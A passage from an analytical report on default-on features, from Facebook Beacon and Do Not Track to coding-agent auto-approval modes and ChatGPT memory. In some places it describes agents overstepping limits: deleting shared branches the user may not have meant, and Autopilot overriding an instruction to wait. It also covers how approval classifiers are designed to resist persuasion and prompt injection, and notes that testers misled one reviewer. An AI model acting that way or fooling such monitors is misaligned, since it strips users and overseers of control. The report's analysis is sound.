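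A product's behaviour can change even when the model stays the same. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem before it answers, from high to medium because long pauses had made the program appear frozen. Anthropic later called this change wrong and traced users' complaints about quality to it and two other product changes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so people reported very different symptoms. Releasing a change in stages can limit the damage from a fault, but several staged releases at once can make the cause of a problem harder to find.

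Some of the Kubernetes rules would carry over easily to autonomy features. A company could guarantee an off switch when a feature first becomes the default, add a separate setting each time it expands what the agent can do, and publish the history of its defaults. The requirement that a feature be complete is harder to apply, because developers can't list everything an agent might do with access to a user's files the way they can list the functions an API must perform. A new model may also fail in ways that the old one didn't.

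Keeping the model fixed would keep earlier tests relevant. GitHub offers something close to this for Copilot: "long-term support" models that it maintains for a year so that companies can build their work around them. But a company that freezes a model also keeps the model's faults and misses improvements like those Anthropic made to auto mode's classifier before August.

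## What happened when earlier technologies changed their defaults?

Facebook, Microsoft and Google have all switched features on for people who hadn't asked for them. Facebook backed down within weeks, after its members discovered that it was publishing their purchases. Microsoft turned on a privacy signal by default in its browser, but advertisers refused to honour it. Automatic software updates worked much better, although in July 2024 a faulty one crashed millions of computers at once.

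### Facebook Beacon

On 6 November 2007, Facebook launched Beacon, which showed members' activity on other companies' websites to their Facebook friends. If a member rented a film from Blockbuster's site, Blockbuster sent the details to Facebook, which posted them on the member's profile. More than 40 companies joined, and Facebook told them the posts would work as word-of-mouth promotion. According to a US appeal court's ruling in *Lane v. Facebook* (Hug, 2012), Facebook never required members to give their consent.

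A pop-up let members opt out, but it disappeared after about ten seconds, and Beacon then published the purchase. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who dissented from Hug's opinion, pointed out that someone who was answering the phone or looking at another window might never have seen it. Sean Lane, the lead plaintiff, said that he had bought a ring as a surprise for his wife and that Facebook announced the purchase to his more than 700 friends. His wife asked him about the ring before he could give it to her.

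*Facebook Lets Users Darken Beacon* (Boulton, 2007) reports that more than 50,000 users signed an online petition and that Facebook made Beacon opt-in about three weeks after the launch. Infopackets' *Facebook's Mea Culpa* names Overstock, Coca-Cola and Travelocity as partners that pulled out. On 5 December, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised and introduced a control that turned Beacon off completely. He explained in Facebook's *Announcement* (2007) that the company had wanted Beacon to work without people having to touch it, so if someone forgot to decline, Beacon still shared the information. Microsoft made a similar retreat in 2024 over Windows Recall, which stores snapshots of a user's screen.

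Making Beacon opt-in stopped Facebook from publishing purchases without permission. But Salon's *Facebook finally lets users turn off privacy-invading ads* (2007) reported that programmers had found partner sites still sending Facebook information about members who hadn't opted in. Zuckerberg promised that Facebook wouldn't store this information if a member had declined to share it or turned Beacon off. A company can therefore make the visible part of a feature opt-in while continuing to collect data by default.

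Nineteen people sued Facebook and several of its partners in August 2008. The settlement they submitted to the court in September 2009 would require Facebook to end Beacon and pay $9.5 million. About $3 million was for lawyers' fees, administration and payments to the named plaintiffs. The other $6.5 million or so would set up a charity to promote online privacy, with Facebook's director of public policy as one of its three board members. Other members whose purchases Facebook had published got no money.

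The appeal court upheld the settlement in September 2012, two to one. Hug reasoned that dividing the money among so many people would have given each a trivial amount. Kleinfeld objected that the agreement banned only programs with the Beacon name, so Facebook could relaunch the original version under another one. The lawsuit had challenged only the few weeks in which Beacon was opt-out, but the settlement also stopped members from suing over the much longer opt-in period.

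The settlement also relied on a default. Facebook notified 3,663,651 affected members, mostly by email, that the settlement would cover them unless they opted out. Only 108 did, or about three in every 100,000. The trial judge counted this in the settlement's favour, but the number who stayed in, like the organ donation figures for opt-out countries, includes people who never considered the question. The judge also noted that no government agency had objected, although the US Federal Trade Commission later issued privacy orders against Facebook.

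### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a signal that a browser could attach to every request it sent to a website. A value of 1 meant that the user preferred not to be tracked, and 0 meant that the user preferred to allow it. If the browser sent nothing, the user had expressed no preference. The signal relied on websites and advertisers to stop following people from site to site when asked, because it didn't block anything itself. A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, was still drafting the rules in 2012.

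Users of Firefox, Safari, Opera and Chromium had to turn on the "do not track" signal themselves, according to *Do Not Track Does Not Conquer* (Willis, 2012). In May 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send it by default. People setting up Windows 8 would see the option with "do not track" already selected.

Microsoft's chief privacy officer, Brendon Lynch, defended the decision in a company blog post, *To Track or Not to Track?*, citing a survey in which 68% of respondents were "not OK" with targeted advertising. He also argued that every setting has to start in some state, and that Microsoft had simply chosen the one that favoured privacy.

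Roy Fielding, who co-wrote the standard, thought this would destroy the signal's value. A website can't tell whether a 1 was chosen by the user or sent by default. As long as every browser leaves the signal off by default, a 1 can only come from someone who chose it. Once a popular browser sends it automatically, a 1 can also come from people who have never thought about tracking, and a website that wants to track them can argue that they expressed no preference. IAPP's *Web software to ignore DNT by default setting* (2012) quotes Fielding: "The only reason DNT exists is to express a non-default option." *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the final text of the standard, required browsers to send the signal only when it reflected a deliberate choice by the user.

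In September 2012, Fielding changed Apache, the software that about 60% of websites used, so that it ignored the signal from Internet Explorer 10. The Register's *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting* (2012) reported that he called Microsoft's default a deliberate abuse of open standards. His change also reduced privacy for the browser's users who did object to tracking, because Apache would now ignore their signal too.

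According to MediaPost's *Can Apache's Do-Not-Track Killer Survive?*, many observers thought Internet Explorer 10 complied with the W3C's standards, and Lynch had pointed out that the working group hadn't finished writing a standard. Microsoft could also say that people saw the option during set-up and left it on, but many of them would probably have left it off just as readily if that had been the default.

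On 9 October 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, a consortium of American trade associations, announced that its members didn't have to honour Do Not Track signals set by a browser maker, and that it wouldn't penalise companies that ignored them. Its *DAA Statement on DNT Browser Settings* argued that an automatic signal represented the browser maker's choice and not the user's. The argument was fair, but it applied equally to the advertisers' own system, which tracked people until they opted out. More than 16 million people had visited the consortium's websites to learn about their options, and only a little over 1 million had used them. The consortium had no better evidence than Microsoft about whether people who left the default alone wanted targeted advertising.

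Two members of Congress, Joe Barton and Edward Markey, accused advertisers who opposed Do Not Track of putting "profits over privacy", The Next Web reported in *US Congress’ Privacy Caucus says DAA’s anti-‘Do Not Track’ stance* (2012). The two couldn't force companies to honor Do Not Track because no law required it.

On 3 April 2015, Microsoft gave in and announced that future versions of its browsers would leave the Do Not Track signal off unless the user turned it on (Microsoft, 2015). It explained that websites could otherwise argue that the signal didn't reflect the user's preference and decline to honour it.

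The standard still failed after the reversal. *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (W3C, 2018) reported that all the major browsers could send the signal, but websites still had little reason to act on it. The W3C closed the working group responsible for the standard on 17 January 2019, citing stalled adoption (Jia, 2019).

Microsoft's default was probably not the main cause of this failure. It mainly gave advertisers a respectable reason to refuse the signal, which would have suited them anyway. They had been trying to weaken the standard in other ways. Willis describes a plan by two trade groups to keep collecting data from people who sent the signal and only stop showing them targeted advertisements. Another group wanted an exemption for marketing, which would have covered most of what the signal was meant to stop. Websites also had almost four years to adopt the standard after Microsoft reversed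 its default.

A protective default can fail when it depends on people who lose money by honoring it. This problem doesn't arise when the browser itself blocks tracking. Willis concluded in 2012 that blocking tools, which users had to install themselves, were still the only guaranteed protection.

### Automatic updates

Automatic updates are the strongest precedent in favour of default-on features. A security fix protects only the computers that install it, and many people don't install updates when the decision is left to them. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) found that 45.2% of people visiting Google's servers in mid-2008 were not using the latest version of their browser. An outdated browser can let a malicious website infect a computer as soon as the user opens the site.

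Microsoft had been pushing Windows users towards automatic updates for several years. With Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, released in August 2004, it turned on the system's firewall by default and urged users to turn on automatic updates. Users could still choose between four settings: install updates automatically (which Microsoft recommended), download them and ask when to install, only notify the user, or do nothing.

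Google released its Chrome browser in September 2008. Chrome checked for updates every five hours, then downloaded and installed them in the background without asking. The new version took effect when the user next restarted the browser. As of April 2009, these updates were on by default and users could not turn them off. By comparison, users typically had to make about ten decisions to update the Opera browser, from accepting a licence to choosing where to install it.

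Duebendorfer and Frei used this difference to measure how well each approach worked. Browsers send their version number to each website, so the researchers could use Google's server logs to track how quickly people moved to a new release. They compared Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Opera over the first 21 days after an update, looking only at updates within the same major version. They left out Internet Explorer because it sent only its major version number. *New Browser Security Paper* (Frei, 2009) reports that 97% of Chrome users had the latest version after 21 days, the highest share of the four.

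Duebendorfer worked for Google, and Dark Reading's *Google Chrome Update Scheme Beats Firefox, Safari, Opera* said this might have biased the study but didn't invalidate its findings. People who tried a browser within months of its release may also have been unusually keen on new software, but that can't explain much of Chrome's result because its users only had to restart the browser to update. The study measured how many people had the fixes but didn't measure how many attacks the fixes prevented.

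Many people who avoided updates had sensible reasons. After an earlier study, some wrote to the researchers to complain that updates interrupted their work, broke their systems or changed an interface they liked. Silent installation solves the first problem but not the other two. Duebendorfer and Frei acknowledged that it shifts control from the user to the vendor. They thought most people had already accepted this with web applications, whose makers can change them at any time.

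Microsoft tested that acceptance in 2016, when it began distributing the free upgrade from Windows 7 and 8.1 to Windows 10 as a "recommended" update. Computers that installed recommended updates automatically then downloaded the new operating system and prompted the user to install it. At one stage, closing the prompt with the X in the corner didn't cancel the scheduled upgrade. Many people complained that Microsoft had upgraded their computers against their will, and the company added a clear option to decline shortly before the free offer ended. Because Microsoft had delivered a different product through a channel that people trusted for security fixes, anyone who turned off automatic updates in response would also have lost those fixes.

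### The CrowdStrike failure

Automatic updates can also spread a mistake quickly. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a configuration file that made Windows crash. The crashes affected millions of devices (The Hacker News, 2024) and disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare services. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

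According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, the company already tried new versions of Falcon on its own staff and then on early adopters before offering them to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty file was Rapid Response Content, which CrowdStrike used to help Falcon recognise new attacks, rather than a new version of the program. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* explains that this content had not gone through the same tests and reviews. A customer who had deliberately stayed a version behind could therefore still receive the file.

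A good record made CrowdStrike less cautious. The company had tested the new type of content in March and then released several files of that type without trouble. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the company cited those successes and its trust in an automated checker as reasons for releasing the July files. The checker had a bug and missed an error in them.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike (2024) promised to send such files to a small group of computers first, expand the release in stages and let customers decide when and where to install them. It also hired two outside security firms to review its code and release process, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). A staged release would probably have caught this fault early, because the first computers to receive the file would have crashed. Chrome had a version of this protection by 2009,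 when Google's servers could offer a new update to only a fraction of the browsers that checked for one.

The failure is a reason not to update every computer at once, but it isn't a reason to give up automatic updates. Manual updates would have protected some companies from the July file but left many more exposed to the attacks that such files help detect.

### How the three cases compare

| | Beacon | Do Not Track in Internet Explorer 10 | Automatic updates |
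|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Facebook and its partners, and members who liked sharing purchases | Users who dislike tracking, but only if websites comply | Users, the people whom an infected computer might attack, and the vendor, which has fewer old versions to support |
| Who bears the harm? | Members whose purchases became public | Advertisers who comply, and users whose deliberate choice became easier to dismiss | Users whose computers break, and everyone who depends on those computers |
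| Can the harm be undone? | No, because friends have already seen the purchase | Partly: Microsoft changed the default, but websites still didn't adopt the signal | Usually, by repairing the computer, though not the lost time |
| Is refusal easy? | Hard at first, then easy once Facebook added an off switch | Easy for users, and for websites too | Easy in Windows XP, impossible in Chrome in 2009 |

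The interests involved help explain which of these defaults lasted. Ease of refusal doesn't, since Chrome's updates were the hardest to refuse and Do Not Track was among the easiest. A security fix usually benefits both the user and the vendor, and the vendor can deliver it alone. Beacon helped Facebook's advertising business but harmed its members, and Do Not Track needed help from companies that would have lost money because of it. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a company should be able to say who benefits from a new default before defending it on the grounds that users can turn it off.

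Like an automatic update, auto-approval in a coding agent can benefit the user, who spends less time answering prompts. But as with Beacon, some of the harm it can do is permanent, since nobody can retrieve a password once an agent has leaked it. Claude Code users can opt out fairly easily, at least if they notice the change.

The case for automatic updates only partly applies to agents. A security update repairs a known flaw, and the vendor can count how many computers have it, whereas auto-approval removes a check on actions that nobody can list in advance. Attackers can also use an unpatched computer against strangers, which is a reason to update it even if its owner is reluctant, but a developer who keeps permission prompts on mostly slows down their own work.

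Beacon announced members' purchases to their friends, so people found out quickly and could all complain about the same thing. Critics of an AI agent may not have that advantage, because an agent's mistakes vary from one user to the next and can stay hidden. A few weeks without complaints after a new default are therefore much weaker evidence that the default is working well than they would have been for Beacon.

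Do Not Track depended on websites' goodwill, a problem that applies to only some of an agent's protections. Anthropic can block a dangerous command inside Claude Code without asking anyone's permission. But if an agent asked every website it visited not to keep the user's data, the websites could ignore the request.

Something similar to CrowdStrike's failure could happen when an AI company replaces the model behind a default-on feature. Customers may have accepted the feature, and even chosen a version of the program, without controlling the part that changes. But a staged release can catch a faulty configuration file because it crashes one computer after another in the same way, while it may miss a worse model if the model's mistakes are rare.

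## How did coding agents come to act without asking by default?

In spring 2026, three coding agents gained a mode for working with few or no permission prompts, but only Anthropic's Claude Code now starts in that mode by default. In November 2026, developers who used OpenAI's Codex or GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code editor still had to choose it, although two news sites had reported that VS Code switched its version on for everyone.

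Before these modes existed, developers who tired of approval prompts often gave up the protection altogether. Claude Code had a `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option, and Codex had a Full Access mode. VS Code users could type `/yolo` into the chat to approve everything, according to GitHub's (2026) notes on the February release. Other developers wrote rules that approved whole categories of commands. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI let it run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Anthropic and OpenAI both presented their new modes as a middle way between constant prompts and no checks.

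### Auto mode's eight months from preview to default

Anthropic offered auto mode to Team plan customers on 24 March 2026 and said that Enterprise and API customers would get it within days. It worked with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and in the desktop app it stayed off until someone enabled it in the settings. Anthropic took auto mode out of preview and made it generally available on 10 July, but didn't change the mode in which sessions began. On 14 August, it made auto mode the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers.

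Auto mode's classifier processes some extra text at each check, so making the mode the default could have used up more of each subscriber's allowance. Anthropic stopped charging these subscribers for the checks on 7 August, the day it announced the change, and planned to do the same for Enterprise and API customers and for those who reach Claude through a cloud provider. In late November, according to Anthropic, separate classifier calls still counted towards those customers' usage, but there were no separate calls when its servers did the checking as part of the model's ordinary work.

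On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This extended the default beyond programming. Anthropic had used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but its published results come only from Claude Code, so they offer little evidence about mistakes that programmers rarely face, such as an assistant sending a private document to the wrong colleague.

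By 24 November, the default in recent versions of Claude Code applied to interactive sessions on every plan and provider. Anthropic's announcement listed no further change on 28 November.

### Who got a question and who got a notice

Anthropic asked people who had already saved a different starting mode, once, whether they wanted to switch. It told people who had never chosen a starting mode about the change without asking them.

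It had already built the question, so it could have asked everyone and learned how many developers wanted auto mode. But a question at the start of a session interrupts people who have no opinion, and many of them would have clicked whatever made it go away.

Developers who stay in Manual mode, where Claude Code still asks before most actions, keep getting offers to switch to auto mode. When Claude Code asks permission to run a shell command, one possible answer is "Yes, and switch to auto mode". When it presents a plan, the first option usually approves the plan and also turns on auto mode. Neither choice brings up a warning, whereas a developer who turns off all checks must first accept responsibility in a separate dialogue. The offers are convenient for someone who has just decided that the prompts are a nuisance, but a developer who wants to stay in Manual mode has to refuse them repeatedly,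 while accepting one turns on auto mode for the rest of the session.

Some Claude Code sessions still start in Manual mode. This happens in organisations with the HIPAA configuration for health data, where the terminal displays a line explaining that auto mode isn't the default and which keys turn it on. It also happens if the developer has picked an older model, such as Opus 4.5, or if Anthropic has temporarily turned auto mode off from its own servers, which it can do quickly after discovering a fault.

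Developers also run Claude Code from scripts when nobody is there to answer a prompt, for example to review new code overnight. These non-interactive runs start in Manual mode too. Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless a rule or the developer's own program approves it, so a badly prepared script is more likely to fail than to do damage. Before version 2.1.302, some of these runs could start in auto mode, for instance if the developer had turned off usage reporting. Anthropic changed this after it had extended auto mode to interactive sessions on every plan.

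### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code first compares each tool call with fixed rules written by the developer or their organisation. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. In auto mode, rules that require a prompt still work, but Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier would otherwise never check the commands that can do the most damage. The suspended rules apply again when the developer leaves auto mode.

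When no rule covers an action, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without asking. Developers can review these edits afterwards through version control, which records changes to the code. Sensitive files, including the agent's own settings, are exceptions, and Claude Code also asks the user the first time the agent tries to read something outside the project.

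Most other actions, including shell commands that change something and requests to external services, go to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block an action, the second stage reasons about the action before making the final decision. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, though in other tests it also increased the share of dangerous actions allowed.

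The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is harder than recognising that the action is risky. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project). The agent deleted branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode should block this, because the request was vague and the deletion permanent. Telling the agent that it may "force-push", which can overwrite a project's shared history, also doesn't lift the block unless the user names the branch.

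Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push" or "wait until I review". The classifier rereads the conversation at every check, so it can miss a limit that was removed when Claude Code shortened a long conversation. A fixed rule is safer for anything the agent must never do.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's explanations and the results that tools return. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps hostile instructions in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. It also means the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented. A separate filter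 scans tool results for prompt injection and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

Anthropic lists leaking code or secrets to outside destinations among the actions that auto mode's classifier should never approve, so a user who wants to send such material must leave auto mode or run the command personally. When Claude Code is running in a terminal and recognises a command to delete the home folder or the whole disk, it asks the user and refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes. This protection mainly covers the standard deletion commands, and an agent can delete the same files in other ways.

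When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the manual prompts return. Users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the blocked action. Non-interactive runs originally ended at this point, but by November Claude Code instead refused the action and let the agent continue.

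Auto mode's rules have also changed. While Manual was still the default, Anthropic's engineering write-up listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the actions that auto mode blocked. By late November, auto mode allowed it by default, unless the push broke another rule. Anthropic had meanwhile added other blocks, including one on sharing links to public services when the link itself contains the content, and replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 as the usual classifier. A developer who turned on auto mode in spring and hasn't changed the settings since now has permissions that are looser in some places and stricter in others.

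### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review in late April 2026 for Codex, which already did most of its work without permission prompts. By default, Codex works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Inside the sandbox, the agent can edit project files and run routine commands without asking. It needs approval only to do something outside the sandbox, such as using the internet.

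Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, based on OpenAI's own use of Codex. The agent carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but Auto-review sent them to a second agent, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask after the other three. These proportions come from one company with its own settings. A team whose work constantly needs the internet would have more requests to review.

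OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the mode as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The mode leaves the sandbox unchanged and replaces only the reviewer of requests to go beyond it. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer usually receives tool results and the agent's visible updates to the user. This gives it more context but may also expose it to hostile text in tool results. OpenAI says its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and that it is fixing these weaknesses.

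When the reviewer that replaces the user refuses an action, Codex tells the agent not to attempt it another way. Codex ends the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it despite the user's approval.

OpenAI's post introduces Auto-review as "a safer default for deploying coding agents", but developers had to select it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June and found that Codex sent approval requests to the user by default. Codex inside VS Code still did so on 18 November. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists Auto-Review there as a separate option from "Default Permissions", under which Codex asks the user. OpenAI may have changed the default in its own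 apps since June.

Michael and Roesner criticise commercial agents for often making users choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that offer little transparency or control. This is partly unfair to these two products, because OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy, Claude Code can print its full list of rules, and users can customise both. But developers can't tell from a policy how a model will apply it to a particular command.

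### Did VS Code switch Autopilot on for everyone?

Microsoft introduced Autopilot in version 1.111 of VS Code on 9 March 2026, about two weeks before auto mode. It was one of three permission levels for Copilot. "Default Approvals" kept the prompts. "Bypass Approvals" removed them, but the agent still stopped if it had a question. Autopilot approved every tool call without having a second model check it. It also answered the agent's questions on the user's behalf, so the agent could continue until the task was finished.

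Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot (Preview) for AI Prompts* (2026) compared the levels on an editorial task. With Default Approvals, the agent stopped nine times in one test and 13 in another. The reviewer then told it to stop and ask which code repository to link to if it found more than one. With Bypass Approvals, it asked and waited, but with Autopilot it asked, got no immediate answer and made the decision itself. Overriding an explicit instruction to wait transfers more control to the agent than removing some security prompts does.

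At first, most developers had to turn on a setting to make Autopilot available, then select it and confirm a warning. According to NT Compatible's *Visual Studio Code 1.111 Arrives With Autopilot, Agent‑Scoped Hooks and More*, Autopilot was already "enabled by default" in Insiders, the early test version of VS Code.

On 10 June, Microsoft announced that Autopilot was "now enabled by default in VS Code". Techzine reported that the new version enabled it "by default for all users", and Neowin's *Microsoft releases Visual Studio Code 1.124 with smarter autonomous AI agents* also said it was on by default. A reader could reasonably conclude that Copilot had stopped asking for approval.

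Autopilot was almost certainly available by default, like Firefox's AI features, but not on by default. The announcement, Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.124* (2026), still labels Autopilot a preview and gives a separate setting for the permission level of new chats. Microsoft most likely removed the first step, turning on the preview, so that Autopilot appeared in everyone's menu. GitHub (2026), in its summary of the June releases, calls Autopilot a permission level and doesn't mention any change to how sessions start. Microsoft's documentation from 18 November lists "Manual permissions" as the default and says that anyone who selects Autopilot for the first time gets a warning.

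One exception is VS Code's separate window for managing agents, where a developer can give an agent its own working copy of a project, called a worktree. These sessions always use "Allow all", which runs every tool call without confirmation, even if the developer chose a worktree only for tidiness. The separate copy keeps the agent's edits away from the developer's own files, but by itself it doesn't stop a command from deleting something elsewhere or sending data out.

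By November, VS Code also had a closer equivalent to auto mode, called "Assisted permissions". A language model assesses each tool call and approves those it rates as low risk. It passes the rest to the user, whereas with Anthropic's classifier the agent normally has to find another approach. Users have to select this level too, and confirm a warning. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.147* added a setting that lets users specify what the model should allow, for instance that tests may run freely but installing new software needs approval.

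### Who approves, and what limits remain

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review | VS Code's Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do new sessions start in it? | Yes, for most interactive sessions | No, at least inside VS Code | No |
| Who approves a risky action? | The classifier | The reviewer agent, if the action would leave the sandbox | Nobody |
| What else limits the agent? | Fixed rules, and a sandbox if the user turns one on | The sandbox | A sandbox, if one is on |
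| Who can turn it off? | The user, an administrator or Anthropic | The user, by choosing another mode | The user or an administrator |

All three modes let a developer start a long task and leave, but they have different safeguards against the agent's bad decisions. Codex's sandbox can block an action even if the agent never submits it for review, but the agent can still damage the project inside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a developer who hasn't set up a sandbox relies mainly on the classifier to stop a harmful shell command. Autopilot has no reviewer, so without a sandbox little besides the agent's own judgement prevents an accident. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is an approver in auto mode and closer to an observer in Autopilot.

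Autopilot gives the agent the most freedom, but it runs only for people who have selected it and accepted a warning. Anthropic's mode has more safeguards, but it also runs for people who have done neither. Whether Anthropic's mode is riskier overall depends on how well its classifier performs compared with the users who previously reviewed the prompts and approved nearly all of them.

VS Code users can leave Autopilot by picking another option from a menu, about as easily as Claude Code users can leave auto mode for a session. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*, an enterprise can also turn off VS Code's global auto-approval so that developers can't turn it back on.

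## Do users know about, and agree to, features that are switched on for them?

A developer whose Claude Code session starts in auto mode can at least watch the agent run commands, but users don't see an assistant's memory working. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues found in *Personalization in Practice* that 68% of 400 American ChatGPT users hadn't known that it kept memories about them. OpenAI has nevertheless treated users who had memory switched on as having agreed to a broader version of the feature, except in Europe, where people had to switch on the 2025 version themselves.

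### How ChatGPT's memory grew

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024. Its announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), explained that users could ask the assistant to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. ChatGPT stored these "saved memories" as a list of notes that the user could read and delete. Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea got the feature in April 2024, and free users in September.

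In April 2025, ChatGPT also began to use past conversations that it hadn't saved as memories. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record how each later version reached users who took no action. "Europe" here means the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

| Date | What changed | What people who did nothing got |
|---|---|---|
| April and May 2025 | On the Plus and Pro plans, memory could draw on all past chats | Outside Europe, the new version if memory was already on. In Europe, nothing |
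| June 2025 | On free accounts, memory could draw on recent chats | Outside Europe, the new version if memory was already on. In Europe, a prompt to enable it |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT began to update its memories automatically, starting with Plus and Pro users in the US | The new version, with a notice and a way back to saved memories |

Saved memories were on by default everywhere except the EU, according to BGR's *Everything to know about ChatGPT's new memory upgrade for Free users* (2025). Outside the EU, users who already had memory on had usually just left it on.

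OpenAI made the 2026 version because saved memories went out of date and could contradict each other. For example, ChatGPT might remember both that someone was training for a marathon and that they had sprained an ankle, according to OpenAI, as quoted by the technology news site Thurrott. The new version replaces the list of saved memories with a summary that ChatGPT keeps revising. By late October 2026, memory could also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

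OpenAI leaves the new version off by default for healthcare organisations and for companies with its "Regulated Workspace". The contract under which OpenAI handles American patients' data does not cover the feature, so OpenAI tells these customers not to enter such data when using it. As with Claude Code, customers with legal duties of their own get the more cautious default. Personal accounts get the ordinary default, even when people use them to discuss an illness.

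### One choice carried over to a broader feature

When ChatGPT began using past chats in April 2025, OpenAI applied each user's existing memory setting, so the new feature was on for people who had memory on and off for those who had turned it off. Keeping it off for people who had refused memory is fairly safe, since hardly anyone who objected to a short list of notes would want a profile based on every conversation. Treating earlier acceptance as agreement to the new feature is riskier, because a person can easily be happy with the notes and still object to the profile.

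The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected for this reason in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*. He felt in control of saved memories because he could read the notes and delete the unhelpful ones. The new version added a detailed summary of his earlier conversations to each new chat. When he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign for Half Moon Bay, a place he had mentioned in other chats. He also had to repeat an experiment on whether a model could work out where a photo was taken, because ChatGPT already had his location.

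Users like Willison had arguably consented, because by leaving memory on they had accepted that ChatGPT would learn from what they told it, and the new version served the same purpose with more material. OpenAI had said from the start that the assistant could pick up details unprompted. It also announced the change, respected earlier refusals and provided an off switch. Willison thought the new version was closer to how many people already imagined a chatbot worked. In a spring 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans by Wang and colleagues, more than half said they would turn on personalisation based on their earlier chats.

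But this argument assumes that people knew what they had left on, and OpenAI didn't always describe it accurately. Its April 2025 update called saved memories things "you've asked it to remember", so someone who relied on that description would have thought ChatGPT saved only what they asked it to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved in the accounts of volunteers who donated their data, and found that only 4% followed an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same proportion, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates.

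Those percentages show who started each memory, but not whether the user minded. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed indirect ones. They also judged that 84% of the memories were directly based on what the user had said, and many people would be glad not to have to repeat that information.

About 7% of the memories included sensitive information that European law protects more strictly, most often about health. OpenAI says it steers ChatGPT away from remembering such details unless the user asks. The 7% figure is rough because an AI model labelled the memories and agreed with human checkers only 74% of the time. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella found his spouse's name, his child's age and his medications in his own list of memories. He counted 12,112 distinct memories among 766 other users,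 or about 16 each.

An account with memory on is good evidence of agreement for some users and very poor evidence for others. OpenAI could roughly separate the two groups using its own records, which should show who has edited a memory, opened the memory settings or asked ChatGPT to remember something. These users at least knew about the original feature. To find out about everyone else, OpenAI would have to ask them.

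In August 2026, OpenAI released Computer History, which records a user's activity in selected Mac apps and websites so that ChatGPT can refer to it. The feature requires memory but, unlike memory, is off by default.

Health in ChatGPT lets people connect their medical records and Apple Health data. Since 14 September 2026, each new connection has followed the user's general permission setting for plugins, which link ChatGPT to outside services. If the user has never changed that setting, ChatGPT can consult the connected data whenever it seems relevant, but must ask before a sensitive action such as emailing it. OpenAI justified the change by saying more than 70% of Health users already allowed this.

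That is better evidence than a count of accounts left on a default, because OpenAI says these users had chosen the permission. Users must also choose to connect their medical records, so nobody shares them just by ignoring a setting. But up to 30% of the earlier users had not chosen the permission, and similar people who connect their records now will get it unless they notice and change it.

### Do people know that memory is on?

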